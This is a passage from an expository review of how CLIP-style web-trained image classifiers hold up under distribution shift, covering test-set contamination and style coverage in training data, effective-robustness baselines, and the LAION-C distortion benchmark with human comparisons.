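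The improvement probably varies by test set. The paper reports that its recipe scales clearly better than the original on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which also have the most influence on the earlier averages.

Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report a similar imbalance in *SigLIP 2*. The original SigLIP is trained to classify each image-caption pair as matching or not, instead of choosing among captions as CLIP does. SigLIP 2 adds training tasks such as writing captions and filling in masked patches, and changes the data mixture. With the same network and image size (ViT-L/16, 256 pixels wide), it improves on the original by 2.0 points on ImageNet, 2.6 on ImageNetV2 and 5.1 on ObjectNet. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stays at about 5 points.

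### Scores and remaining gaps

The next table lists strong models published between 2021 and 2025. It leaves out newer encoders such as DINOv3 and Meta CLIP 2, as well as general multimodal models used as classifiers, so it isn't a ranking of current systems. A dash means the figure is missing.

| Model | Type | Training images or pairs | ImageNet (%) | V2 (%) | R (%) | Sketch (%) | A (%) | ObjectNet (%) | Source |
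|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best OpenAI CLIP (2021) | Zero-shot | 400 million | 76.2 | 70.1 | 88.9 | 60.2 | 77.2 | 72.3 | Pham and colleagues |
| BASIC (2021) | Zero-shot | 6.6 billion | 85.7 | 80.6 | 95.7 | 76.1 | 85.6 | 82.3 | Pham and colleagues |
| LAION ViT-H/14 (2022) | Zero-shot | 2.3 billion | 78.0 | 70.8 | 89.3 | 66.6 | 59.2 | 69.7 | Cherti and colleagues |
| DFN ViT-L/14 (2023) | Zero-shot | 2 billion | 82.2 | 75.7 | – | – | – | 74.8 | Tschannen and colleagues |
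| Perception Encoder, intermediate version (2025) | Zero-shot | – | 83.3 | 77.8 | – | – | – | 85.8 | Bolya and colleagues |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-g/16 (2025) | Zero-shot | 10 billion | 85.0 | 79.8 | – | – | – | 88.0 | Tschannen and colleagues |
| LAION ViT-H/14, larger images (2022) | Fine-tuned | 2.3 billion, then labelled ImageNet images | 88.5 | 79.6 | 82.3 | 64.6 | 75.7 | – | Cherti and colleagues |

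The final Perception Encoder averages 86.6 percent on its robustness tests. BASIC's scores were remarkable for 2021, but its image encoder first trained on Google's labelled JFT collection. Cherti and colleagues note that researchers could match 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to a JFT label, so the term "zero-shot" fits BASIC only loosely.

Accuracy has changed most on ObjectNet, where the best score in the table rose from 82.3 to 88.0 percent between 2021 and 2025, while ImageNet accuracy stayed near 85. Data selection may affect ObjectNet accuracy. The DFN model and a SigLIP 2 model of similar size are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 82.2 and 82.5 percent, but score 74.8 and 83.0 on ObjectNet. The filter that selected DFN's training data had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, although the two models also differ in training recipe.

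SigLIP 2 is 3 points more accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but the two scores cover different sets of classes. Calculating the gap requires its accuracy on ImageNet images from the shared classes, which is missing, so the next table covers only ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch.

| Model | Gap on ImageNetV2 (points) | Baseline gap at the same ImageNet accuracy (points) | Share closed | Gap on ImageNet-Sketch (points) |
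|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best OpenAI CLIP | 6.1 | 12.0 | 49% | 16.0 |
| BASIC | 5.1 | 9.5 | 47% | 9.6 |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | 7.2 | 11.7 | 39% | 11.4 |
| DFN ViT-L/14 | 6.5 | 10.7 | 39% | – |
| Perception Encoder, intermediate version | 5.5 | 10.3 | 47% | – |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-g/16 | 5.2 | 9.8 | 47% | – |
| LAION ViT-H/14, fine-tuned | 8.9 | 8.4 | Below zero | 23.9 |

The baseline is again the one from Andreassen and colleagues, which gives BASIC a slightly smaller share of the gap closed than the straight line used earlier. From OpenAI's CLIP to SigLIP 2, the gap on ImageNetV2 fell by about one point, but the share closed did not rise. There was more progress on sketches, at least up to BASIC. The fine-tuned model has the highest ImageNet accuracy in the table and the largest gap on both sets.

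### Where label errors limit the reading

At these accuracies, faults in the labels account for a growing share of the counted errors. In 2020, Lucas Beyer and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's validation images as ReaL, which counts more than one answer as correct where an image warrants it. SigLIP 2 scores 85.0 percent with the original labels and 88.5 percent with the new ones. A pure power law such as E = β · C^α, under which error can fall to zero, must therefore fail at some point on the original labels.

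The cause of SigLIP 2's remaining 5.2-point drop on ImageNetV2 is also uncertain. Extra valid labels and less recognisable images explained part of the drop for earlier models and may explain some of this one. But the corrections for these two factors were measured on other models, so they cannot be subtracted directly from SigLIP 2's drop.

Disputed labels can also inflate a fine-tuned model's score, because the model may have learned how ImageNet's annotators chose between plausible answers. The fine-tuned ViT-H/14 leads SigLIP 2 by 3.5 points on the original labels but by only 2.0 on ReaL (90.5 percent against 88.5).

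## Have web-trained models already seen the test domains?

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R count as shifted because ImageNet contains very few drawings, but a web-trained model has probably seen many. It may also have seen some of the test images, since several test sets use images from the web. Its high scores could therefore come from training on the test domains.

A training set can overlap with a test set in two ways. Sample contamination means that the training set contains copies or near-copies of test images. Domain contamination means that it contains images in the style of the test set, even when none is a copy. If a test set includes a particular sketch of a teapot, the same sketch in the training data is sample contamination, while other sketches, whether of teapots or other objects, are domain contamination.

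### OpenAI's search for copies

OpenAI's researchers looked for sample contamination in 35 of the datasets on which they tested CLIP:

1. Run a duplicate detector that compares each test image with the training images.
2. Inspect the closest matches by hand, and set a similarity threshold for each dataset that keeps false matches rare.
3. Split the test set into images above the threshold (the overlap) and images below it (the clean part).
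4. Compare accuracy on the whole test set with accuracy on the clean part.

The median overlap between CLIP's training data and the test datasets was 2.2 percent, and the average was 3.2 percent. Nine datasets had no detected overlap, including ObjectNet, whose photographs are newer than CLIP's training data. Overall accuracy changed by more than 0.1 percentage points on only seven datasets. The largest gain was 0.6 percentage points, on a set of bird photographs with 12.1 percent overlap.

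Such small effects are almost inevitable when the overlap is small. If a share r of the test images has copies in the training data, then

inflation of the score = r · (accuracy on the copies − accuracy on the clean images).

If 2.2 percent of test images also appear in the training data, even a 20-point advantage on those images would add only 0.44 points to the overall score. A copy helps only if its caption contains the answer. In the dataset with the most overlap, 21.5 percent, the task is to identify the country where a photograph was taken. The score rose by only 0.2 points, and the captions of the copies often didn't mention the place.

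The researchers couldn't check how many copies their detector missed among 400 million images. The overlapping images may also be easier or harder than the rest. In one video dataset, many of the images flagged as copies were black transition frames, and accuracy on the overlap was about 20 points lower. These problems make the estimates less certain, but a more basic limitation is that a duplicate detector doesn't measure similarity in style. A training set could contain a million sketches, and the detector would flag none of them if none was a copy of a test image.

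### Pruning LAION to ImageNet's distance

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* looked beyond copies to training images that merely resemble the test images. It measures the resemblance of two images by the cosine similarity of their vectors from a CLIP image encoder, which reflects both subject and style. For a test image t and a training set D,

s(t, D) = the highest similarity between t and any image in D.

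Accuracy rises with the similarity between a test sketch and its closest training image. Where that similarity was 0.38, a LAION-trained CLIP model classified 35 percent of the test sketches correctly. Where it was close to 1, which means a copy, the model classified up to 69 percent correctly. This doesn't prove that similar training images caused the higher accuracy, because a clear sketch of a common object is probably both easier to recognise and more likely to have similar images on the web.

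The researchers therefore removed the neighbours and trained new models, using ImageNet to decide how much resemblance to allow:

1. Start with LAION-200M, a deduplicated version of a LAION collection of 400 million pairs, and add ImageNet's training images with captions made from their labels.
2. For each test image t, calculate s(t, ImageNet), its similarity to the nearest ImageNet training image.
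3. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to t than that.
4. Train a CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on the remaining images.

After step 3, each test image's nearest training image is exactly as similar to it as its nearest ImageNet image. The table shows accuracies with and without pruning.

| Training data | Images removed (millions) | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
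|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | 0 | 68.7 | 59.7 | 44.0 | 23.3 | 72.9 | 50.2 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 68.7 | 59.6 | 45.1 | 23.4 | 69.5 | 46.9 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 68.3 | 59.5 | 44.1 | 22.7 | 69.4 | 44.8 |
| Pruned for all six test sets | 12.4 | 68.1 | 58.6 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 67.9 | 44.1 |

Pruning for all six test sets lowered accuracy by 6 points on sketches, 5 on renditions, and at most slightly more than a point on the other sets. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score roughly 14 percent on ImageNet-Sketch. Pruning for that set therefore lowered effective robustness only from about 36 points to about 31.

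The same study found that the 400-million-pair LAION collection contains near-copies of 3.1 percent of the ImageNet-Sketch images, so these copies can directly add at most about 3 points of accuracy. ImageNet's own training set contains near-copies of 2.67 percent of the ImageNet validation images, compared with 0.14 percent for LAION. This overlap slightly inflates the in-distribution scores of ImageNet-trained models, which makes them look a little less robust relative to web-trained ones.

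The researchers concluded that close resemblance to the test images isn't the main reason for CLIP's accuracy, and credited the scale and diversity of the data. But they acknowledged that their method removes only images similar to the test images. If the test image is a sketch of a dog, the rule deletes similar sketches of dogs but leaves sketches of cats, from which a model can still learn how drawings represent objects. They couldn't remove every sketch because they had no reliable way to recognise sketches.

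### A classifier for style

For their next study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues sorted 19,000 random LAION images by hand into photographs, renditions and ambiguous cases. They judged mainly by texture, counting images with fine, realistic texture as photographs, even if they were high-quality computer renders, and images with flat or simplified texture as renditions. Collages and tattoos on visible skin were among the ambiguous cases. Two more people relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority vote agreed with the original labels on 93 percent of them.

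Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images and chose one for photographs and another for renditions. They set both to 98 percent precision on validation images, so only 2 percent of the images each one selected were misclassified. At this strict setting, the classifiers found only 41 percent of the photographs and 35 percent of the renditions, so the strict counts below are minimums. The default setting finds more renditions but makes more mistakes.

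| Training set | Images (millions) | Renditions, strict setting | Renditions, default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | 199.7 | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| LAION-200M, pruned for all six test sets | 187.5 | 6.4% | 11.8% |
| ImageNet | 1.3 | 0.4% | 1.2% |

The pruned set still held at least 11,999,276 renditions, although the study's text gives the number as around 11 million. Under the strict setting, pruning had removed only about a quarter of LAION's renditions. The earlier experiment had therefore dealt with sample contamination but left most of the domain contamination.

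### Training on photographs alone

Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the strict classifiers to extract LAION-Natural, a set of 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, a set of 16 million renditions, from LAION-200M. They trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 on LAION-Natural and compared it with models trained on equally large sets that included renditions. Renditions replace 13 million photographs in one "mix" set and 16 million in the other. Another set was drawn at random from LAION-200M.

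They tested the models on five sets of photographs and seven of renditions. Several of these come from DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and rough doodles (Quickdraw). The test sets also included images that did not clearly belong to their intended domain. In a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, a set of renditions, 22 were photographs and 119 were ambiguous. The table therefore also gives accuracies on cleaned versions, which leave such images out.

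| Training set (57 million images) | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) | Photographs, cleaned (%) | Renditions, cleaned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9 | 22.0 | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Mix with 13 million renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Mix with 16 million renditions | 36.9 | 41.5 | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.6 | 40.7 | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in its training data, the model loses 19 points on the standard rendition sets and 22 on the cleaned ones. It is still the most accurate of the four on cleaned photographs, so it isn't a weaker classifier in general. The loss doesn't seem to depend on the amount of data. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller training sets, the photograph-only model again scored about 40% as high as the ordinary one on most of the cleaned rendition sets. They expect the same at larger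 scales, but 57 million images is far fewer than the billions that developers use to train the strongest models.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". As a description of the accuracies, this is too strong. The photograph-only model kept 54 percent of the ordinary model's accuracy on the standard rendition sets and 45 percent on the cleaned ones. Random guessing would score no more than 0.5 percent on any of these sets, so photographs teach a model a good deal about drawings. (Some of the 45 percent may come from renditions that slipped through, because the photograph classifier's precision was 95 percent on a separate test sample.)

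The phrase more accurately describes *effective* robustness. The study plots average accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch against ImageNet accuracy. Among the LAION-trained models compared, those trained on LAION-Natural have the lowest effective robustness, much closer to that of ImageNet-trained networks than to that of models trained on renditions. Most of CLIP's effective robustness on renditions therefore depends on having seen renditions in training.

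On the photographic test sets ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, however, the model trained on LAION-Natural has about the same effective robustness as one trained on unfiltered LAION data, so drawings in the training set can't explain CLIP's advantage there. Another kind of domain contamination still could. For example, the web may contain many more photographs of chairs lying on their backs than ImageNet does. Nobody in these studies sorted the training photographs by viewpoint or background, which would be harder than sorting them by style.

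### How many renditions does a model need?

The two single-style datasets can also be mixed in different proportions. Replacing 13 million of the 57 million photographs with renditions nearly doubled accuracy on the standard rendition test sets without lowering it on photographs. Nguyen and colleagues had found that mixing two web sources gives robustness between the levels each source gives alone, but each of their sources already contained several styles. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the same pattern with one style per source.

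They judged mixtures by average accuracy across photographs and renditions. According to their text, the best ratio of renditions to photographs is between 1:3 and 1:1 and stays in that range as the dataset grows. The graph's caption instead gives 1:1 to 3:1. A 1:1 ratio falls within both ranges, and both ranges have a larger share of renditions than the web does.

Models trained on the random LAION sample did about as well on renditions as those trained on the mix with 13 million renditions, although the sample contains only an estimated 4.5 to 8 million. Its many ambiguous images, which combine photographic and drawn elements, may make up the difference. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to photo sets of different sizes, models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on drawings.

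### Sketches of other things

Neither experiment settles how well a model handles a domain it has seen only in part, which is probably the usual situation on the web. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) separated generalisation to an unseen style (domain generalisation) from generalisation to a new combination of a known object and a known style (compositional generalisation). An example of the second is recognising a sketch of a dog after training on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats.

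They trained small CLIP models on captioned photographs and DomainNet images in chosen styles, keeping the total number of images comparable. Every test used the same sketches from a fixed group of classes, and the model had to choose among all of DomainNet's classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5 |
| Photographs, and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2 |
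| Photographs, and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 27.1 |
| Photographs and four other styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| The same, and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1 |
| The same, and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9 |
| Other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3 |

Adding clip art, paintings, infographics and doodles to the training photographs raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points, although the model had seen no sketches from DomainNet. This closed 43 percent of the gap between training on photographs alone and training on sketches of the tested classes. Diverse styles therefore do teach the model something more general, consistent with the first reading of CLIP's success. But how "unseen" a style is depends on what else is in the training data. Clip art and doodles have a lot in common with sketches, and Kempf and colleagues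 found that some styles helped much more than others and a few slightly lowered accuracy.

More surprisingly, adding sketches of other classes lowered accuracy slightly (second and fifth rows). Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was taking a shortcut. If all the training sketches show certain classes, a model can learn to assign any new sketch to one of them. To test this, they replaced those sketches with ImageNet-Sketch drawings of things that weren't among the possible answers. Accuracy rose by 8 to 9 points, which supports the explanation. With the other styles also included, the model covered 70 percent of the distance to the upper bound.

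This could reconcile the two LAION experiments. The pruned dataset had lost the drawings closest to the test images but kept millions of others, much like the second-to-last row of the table. The model could have combined what it knew about drawing styles with what it knew about objects. LAION-Natural removed the drawings altogether, so a model trained on it could not do this. Kempf and colleagues suggest that compositional generalisation is probably why accuracy held up after pruning, but say that other factors remain possible. Their own training sets had between about 0.5 and 10 million images.

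Models don't always recognize a familiar object in a familiar style if they haven't seen the two together. A model that had seen Quickdraw doodles of some classes correctly classified 50.7 percent of new doodles of those classes, but only 1.7 percent of doodles of other classes. Captions that never mentioned the style made the doodles' final vectors more similar to those of other images, yet accuracy on doodles of the other classes fell to 0.7 percent. Kempf and colleagues found that, in the network's earlier layers, the features for doodles were more separate than those for other styles, so the model may have learned doodles almost as a separate task.

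### Making CLIP forget

Retraining a large CLIP model without a given style is expensive. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to remove knowledge from a finished model instead. They chose DomainNet as the material to forget and trained CLIP on two objectives at once:

- To preserve its general knowledge, the model continued ordinary training on 595,000 image and caption pairs.
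- A small added classifier tried to tell the encoder's features for DomainNet images from random noise, while the encoder learned to make the two indistinguishable.

They also trained a control model on the captions alone. The last column of the table is the difference between the unlearned model and this control.

| Test images | Original CLIP (%) | Control (%) | After unlearning (%) | Effect of unlearning (points) |
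|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet clip art | 64.3 | 67.0 | 53.0 | −14.0 |
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9 | 57.2 | 45.5 | −11.7 |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5 | 80.7 | 73.3 | −7.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 59.7 | 56.8 | 52.7 | −4.1 |
| ImageNet | 54.2 | 52.0 | 48.8 | −3.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3 | 31.5 | 30.7 | −0.8 |

The table gives reason to doubt that the unlearned model approximates a CLIP that never saw such domains, as Son and colleagues assume. Unlearning lowered accuracy on DomainNet's sketches by almost 12 points but on ImageNet-Sketch by less than one, so the model seems to have forgotten DomainNet's particular images more than sketches in general. Unlearning also lowered accuracy on photographs. LAION-Natural provides much cleaner evidence, because it excludes a style from the start of training without reducing accuracy on photographs.

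In a second test, Son and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and measured how its accuracy changed on 33 other datasets. They scored each dataset's distance from ImageNet by averaging a measure based on the images with one based on the class names. The further a dataset was from ImageNet, the less fine-tuning helped or the more it hurt, with a correlation of −0.76. The correlation was only −0.10 for the image measure alone and −0.61 for the class names, so unfamiliar classes probably matter more here than unfamiliar styles. The scores don't measure distance from CLIP's training data, and a dataset far from ImageNet may be very common on the web, so the result is better evidence about the harm from fine-tuning than about what CLIP had already seen.

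### Measuring against more than one reference

If web-trained models have their own training distribution, ImageNet may be the wrong reference for their in-distribution accuracy. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on 15 million YFCC pairs, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the reference was a test set drawn from YFCC. Each group benefited from a reference drawn from the other's training data because its accuracy on that reference was low for its general ability.

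Their solution extends the usual baseline from one ID test set to two. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on a test set drawn from the web collection, the predicted OOD accuracy is

β(x, y) = logit⁻¹( w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b ),

and effective robustness is OOD accuracy − β(x, y). The baseline is now a plane instead of a line. To fit the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b, Shi and colleagues trained models on each dataset and on mixtures of the two. They made the web test sets by matching captions to ImageNet's class names and holding out a balanced selection of images.

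Suppose both weights are 0.5 and b is −0.5 (invented values). An ImageNet model that scores 75 percent on ImageNet and 45 percent on the web test set has a predicted OOD accuracy of 48.7 percent. A web-trained model that scores 60 and 65 percent has a predicted OOD accuracy of 50.3 percent. A baseline that used only ImageNet accuracy would predict a lower OOD accuracy for the web-trained model, and the difference would count as robustness.

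The next table gives effective robustness by both methods for two groups of models. The first group is 14 CLIP models that Shi and colleagues trained on LAION data and used to fit the baseline. The second group, which was not used in the fit, is ready-made LAION models from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP.

| Shifted set | Own LAION models, ImageNet only (points) | Own LAION models, two references (points) | OpenCLIP, ImageNet only (points) | OpenCLIP, two references (points) |
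|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +1.4 | 0.0 | +4.7 | +0.4 |
| ImageNet-R | +9.5 | −0.7 | +39.8 | +7.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +8.7 | −1.1 | +38.9 | −1.3 |
| ObjectNet | +4.2 | +1.8 | +6.9 | −1.4 |
| Average | +6.0 | 0.0 | +22.6 | +1.3 |

Almost all the apparent robustness disappears, apart from 7.5 points on ImageNet-R for the OpenCLIP models. The plane also fits far better than the line. On ImageNet-R, the plane accounts for 98 percent of the variation, compared with 22 percent for the line. Effective robustness also shrinks for ordinary ImageNet models, which are trained without web captions. On CIFAR-10.2, theirs was 3.9 points when CIFAR-10 was the only reference, but 0.6 when ImageNet was added.

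Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models don't have higher effective robustness than standard classifiers. An average near zero is weak evidence for this in the first group of models, because those models were used to fit the plane. Accuracy on LAION images also separates them from the ImageNet models, so the fit will tend to absorb any difference between the two groups. The OpenCLIP results avoid this problem and are more convincing.

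A more serious problem is that the second reference set probably contains renditions, since it is drawn from LAION, where they make up at least 8 percent of images. A model that recognises drawings will score higher on this set, so the plane will predict a high score on ImageNet-Sketch. Controlling for LAION accuracy therefore removes part of the ability that the comparison is supposed to measure. Shi and colleagues assume that the two reference sets are close to each other compared with the shifted sets, but they concede that the shifted sets may be more familiar to web-trained models. Their result agrees with the LAION-Natural experiment, since CLIP's accuracy on drawings is about what its accuracy on web images, which include drawings, would predict.

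The method requires a test set from each model's training distribution, so nobody outside OpenAI can apply it properly to the original CLIP models, whose data are private.

### Does it matter what the gain is called?

A developer who has to sort drawings may reasonably not care whether a model generalises to them or has simply seen many others, as long as it classifies them correctly. Such a developer should want drawings in the training set, so "contamination" is an odd name for them in this case. In the LAION experiments, adding 13 million renditions did not reduce accuracy on the standard photograph sets.

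OpenAI's researchers similarly wrote that CLIP does little about the underlying brittleness of deep learning. Instead, it is meant to get around this brittleness, on the assumption that a large and varied training dataset will make all data effectively in-distribution. They called this assumption naive.

The distinction matters when a developer uses a benchmark score to predict accuracy on other images. If a model scores well on ImageNet-Sketch because it trained on millions of drawings, the score is good evidence of its accuracy on other drawings of the kinds found on the web. It is weak evidence for infrared images or a style that nobody has posted online. Training data may also include a style for only some objects. In experiments by Kempf and colleagues, a model trained on doodles of some classes could correctly classify half of the new doodles of those classes and still fail on nearly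 all doodles of other classes. A developer who relies on coverage therefore needs to check which objects appear in which styles and test the missing combinations separately.

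## How do web-trained models do on shifts the web does not cover?

OpenAI's researchers found that zero-shot CLIP correctly classifies 88 percent of the images in MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of handwritten digits. Logistic regression on the raw pixels, which learns only one weight per pixel for each digit, does better. The researchers searched CLIP's training data for similar images, found almost none, and attributed CLIP's low accuracy to this.

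An accuracy of 88 percent is far above the 10 percent expected from guessing, and CLIP's image encoder does separate the digits. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, trained a new last layer on labelled digits and got 98.1 percent with CLIP's ResNet-50 and 98.8 percent with its ViT-B/32. Zero-shot CLIP's errors therefore seem to come more from matching digits to their names than from telling the digits apart. But the new layer works well only on digits that look like those in its training set.

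### Slight noise on unfamiliar digits

Li, Hong and colleagues compared CLIP with networks pretrained on ImageNet. They trained only the last layer of each model, using clean digits, then tested the models on digits with random noise added at ten strengths. The mildest noise has a standard deviation of 0.08, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

| Pretrained network | Clean digits (%) | Mildest noise (%) | Second level (%) |
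|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 98.1 | 55.4 | 35.9 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 98.4 | 39.8 | 24.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 98.8 | 89.7 | 71.2 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/32 | 98.4 | 69.7 | 51.7 |

A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the clean digits beat the CLIP ResNet-50 by more than 40 points at the mildest noise level. Web pretraining therefore hurt accuracy here, though less than ImageNet pretraining did.

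Li, Hong and colleagues suspect that images with this kind of noise are rare in both training sets. Rotation, which is more common in photographs, reduced accuracy much less. Turning the digits by 10 degrees lowered the CLIP ResNet-50's accuracy by less than 2 points, and under strong rotation the pretrained networks did much better than those trained from scratch.

Training on a few examples of the shift recovers most of the lost accuracy. When the labelled digits included some with the mildest noise, the CLIP ResNet-50 reached 95.9 percent accuracy at that level and 86.3 percent at the second level, which was absent from its training data.

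On photographs of 15 kinds of bird, the order of the two pretrained models reversed. The ImageNet ViT-B/32 fell from 98.3 percent accuracy on clean photographs to 85.9 percent at the fifth noise level, while the CLIP ViT-B/32 fell from 94.4 to 62.9 percent. The comparison favors the ImageNet network because the bird photographs come from ImageNet and it had already trained on their labels. The result also depends on the type of shift: when the photographs lost resolution instead, the ImageNet ResNet-50 fell by 19 points at the fifth level and the CLIP ResNet-50 by 15.

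The strength of a shift matters as much as its type. In another experiment, ResNet-50s trained from scratch on clean and very slightly noisy digits scored 97.4 percent at the fourth noise level, 84.0 at the fifth and 54.8 at the sixth. Testing only at the fourth level would have suggested that noise barely affected them.

### Six artificial distortions

MNIST differs from web photographs in subject as well as style. LAION-C keeps ordinary photographs of ordinary things and changes only how they look. Li, Klein and colleagues designed it as a successor to ImageNet-C, with six distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web:

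- *Mosaic* replaces each tile of the image with a small picture of similar average colour.
- *Glitched* shifts parts of the image sideways and moves the colour channels out of line.
- *Vertical Lines* redraws the image as short, slightly bent vertical strokes.
- *Geometric Shapes* covers it with 150 to 1,000 overlapping squares, circles and stars.
- *Stickers* covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
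- *Luminance Checkerboard* brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid.

Each distortion has five strengths. At the highest strength, either people or a ViT-B scores no better than chance. The images come from the ImageNet validation set, but they are grouped into 16 broad classes such as "dog", "boat" and "tool", because people can't choose quickly among 1,000. Each class has 273 original images, giving 131,040 distorted images across all classes, distortions and strengths.

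Li, Klein and colleagues tested 58 models. The next table gives the scores of one of them, a ViT-H/14 pretrained on two billion LAION pairs and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, before and after further training on 336,000 distorted ImageNet images. The other columns give human scores and the best score for each distortion among the 18 models with published scores. All scores are averages over the five distortion strengths.

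| Distortion | ViT-H/14 (%) | After training on the distortions (%) | Best model (%) | Best person (%) | Average person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
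| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| None (clean images) | 99.8 | 99.2 | – | – | – |

The distortions lower the ViT-H/14's accuracy by an average of 42.5 points. Training on them recovers about 30 of those points, so the distorted images still contain enough information for an average accuracy of at least 88 percent. Li, Klein and colleagues present this as a check that the task is solvable, not as a remedy. They suspect the retrained model relies partly on cues that people would not use.

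Web pretraining doesn't clearly help on LAION-C. A ViT-B/32 pretrained on LAION and a ViT-B/16 pretrained on the larger ImageNet have almost the same ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning, 85.4 and 85.5 percent, but on LAION-C the LAION model scores 36.4 percent and the ImageNet model 47.1. The two networks divide images into patches of different sizes, which may account for some of the difference. Fine-tuning on ImageNet also tends to remove the effective robustness of web-trained models, so these scores may understate how well a zero-shot CLIP model would do.

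Two general multimodal models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose among the class names without fine-tuning on the task. On a sample of 48,000 images, GPT-4o scored 54.1 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2 percent. When they misclassified a Stickers image, they often named something shown in one of the small patches.

### Are the distortions really rare on the web?

Li, Klein and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. One is a search of LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, which easily found images with similar noise, blur, fog and compression. The search shows that such images exist in LAION, but not how common they are, and it doesn't establish that LAION-C's distortions are absent. Photo mosaics and glitch art have followings online, and the code for LAION-C's Glitched distortion is based on a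 public tool for making glitch art.

The models' scores were lower and varied more widely on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes, where they had plateaued at a high accuracy. But difficulty is a poor measure of novelty, because a distortion that hides most of an object is hard however familiar it is. The Stickers distortion, for example, covers between 66 and 92 percent of the object, and even the best human participant classified only about a third of those images correctly.

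The most direct evidence is a measured distance between image collections, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A CLIP ViT-B turns every image into a vector, and the distance compares the averages m and covariance matrices C of the two sets of vectors:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr( C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½ ),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance from LAION is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports the claim about the two collections as a whole. It can't rule out that LAION has a million mosaics, because a million images hardly move the average of two billion. The distance also reflects subject matter. A photograph collection restricted to 16 kinds of object would be some distance from LAION without any distortion.

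The evidence makes it likely that the models had seen far fewer images like these than blurred or compressed images, but they may still have seen some.

### People and models on the same distortions

The human scores come from 19 students who each classified 600 images in a dark room, for a total of 11,400 trials. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and could earn a small bonus for high accuracy. Their practice images had different distortions from the test images.

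The best single model, a very large vision transformer called EVA, averages 67.5 percent over the six distortions. The average person scores 47.0 percent, and the average of the best human scores is 55.2 percent. In 2018, people were still far ahead of the best networks on distorted images.

Several features of the comparison favour the models. Each participant apparently saw only two of the distortions, so the top human score on each comes from a pool of about six people, while the top model score comes from 18 models. The models had trained on more than a million ImageNet photographs, and the test photographs come from the same source. The models also had no time limit. People did better than every model on Vertical Lines at full strength, and their best scores on Mosaic and Glitched are slightly higher than the models'.

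The models' largest leads are on the distortions that hide parts of the image or change its brightness. When the Stickers distortion covers nearly the whole object, some models still name it correctly, probably from bits of background between the patches. Relying on the background helps on this test but would cause errors when an object appears in an unusual setting, such as a cow on sand.

To see whether people and models fail on the same images, Li, Klein and colleagues calculated error consistency,

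κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

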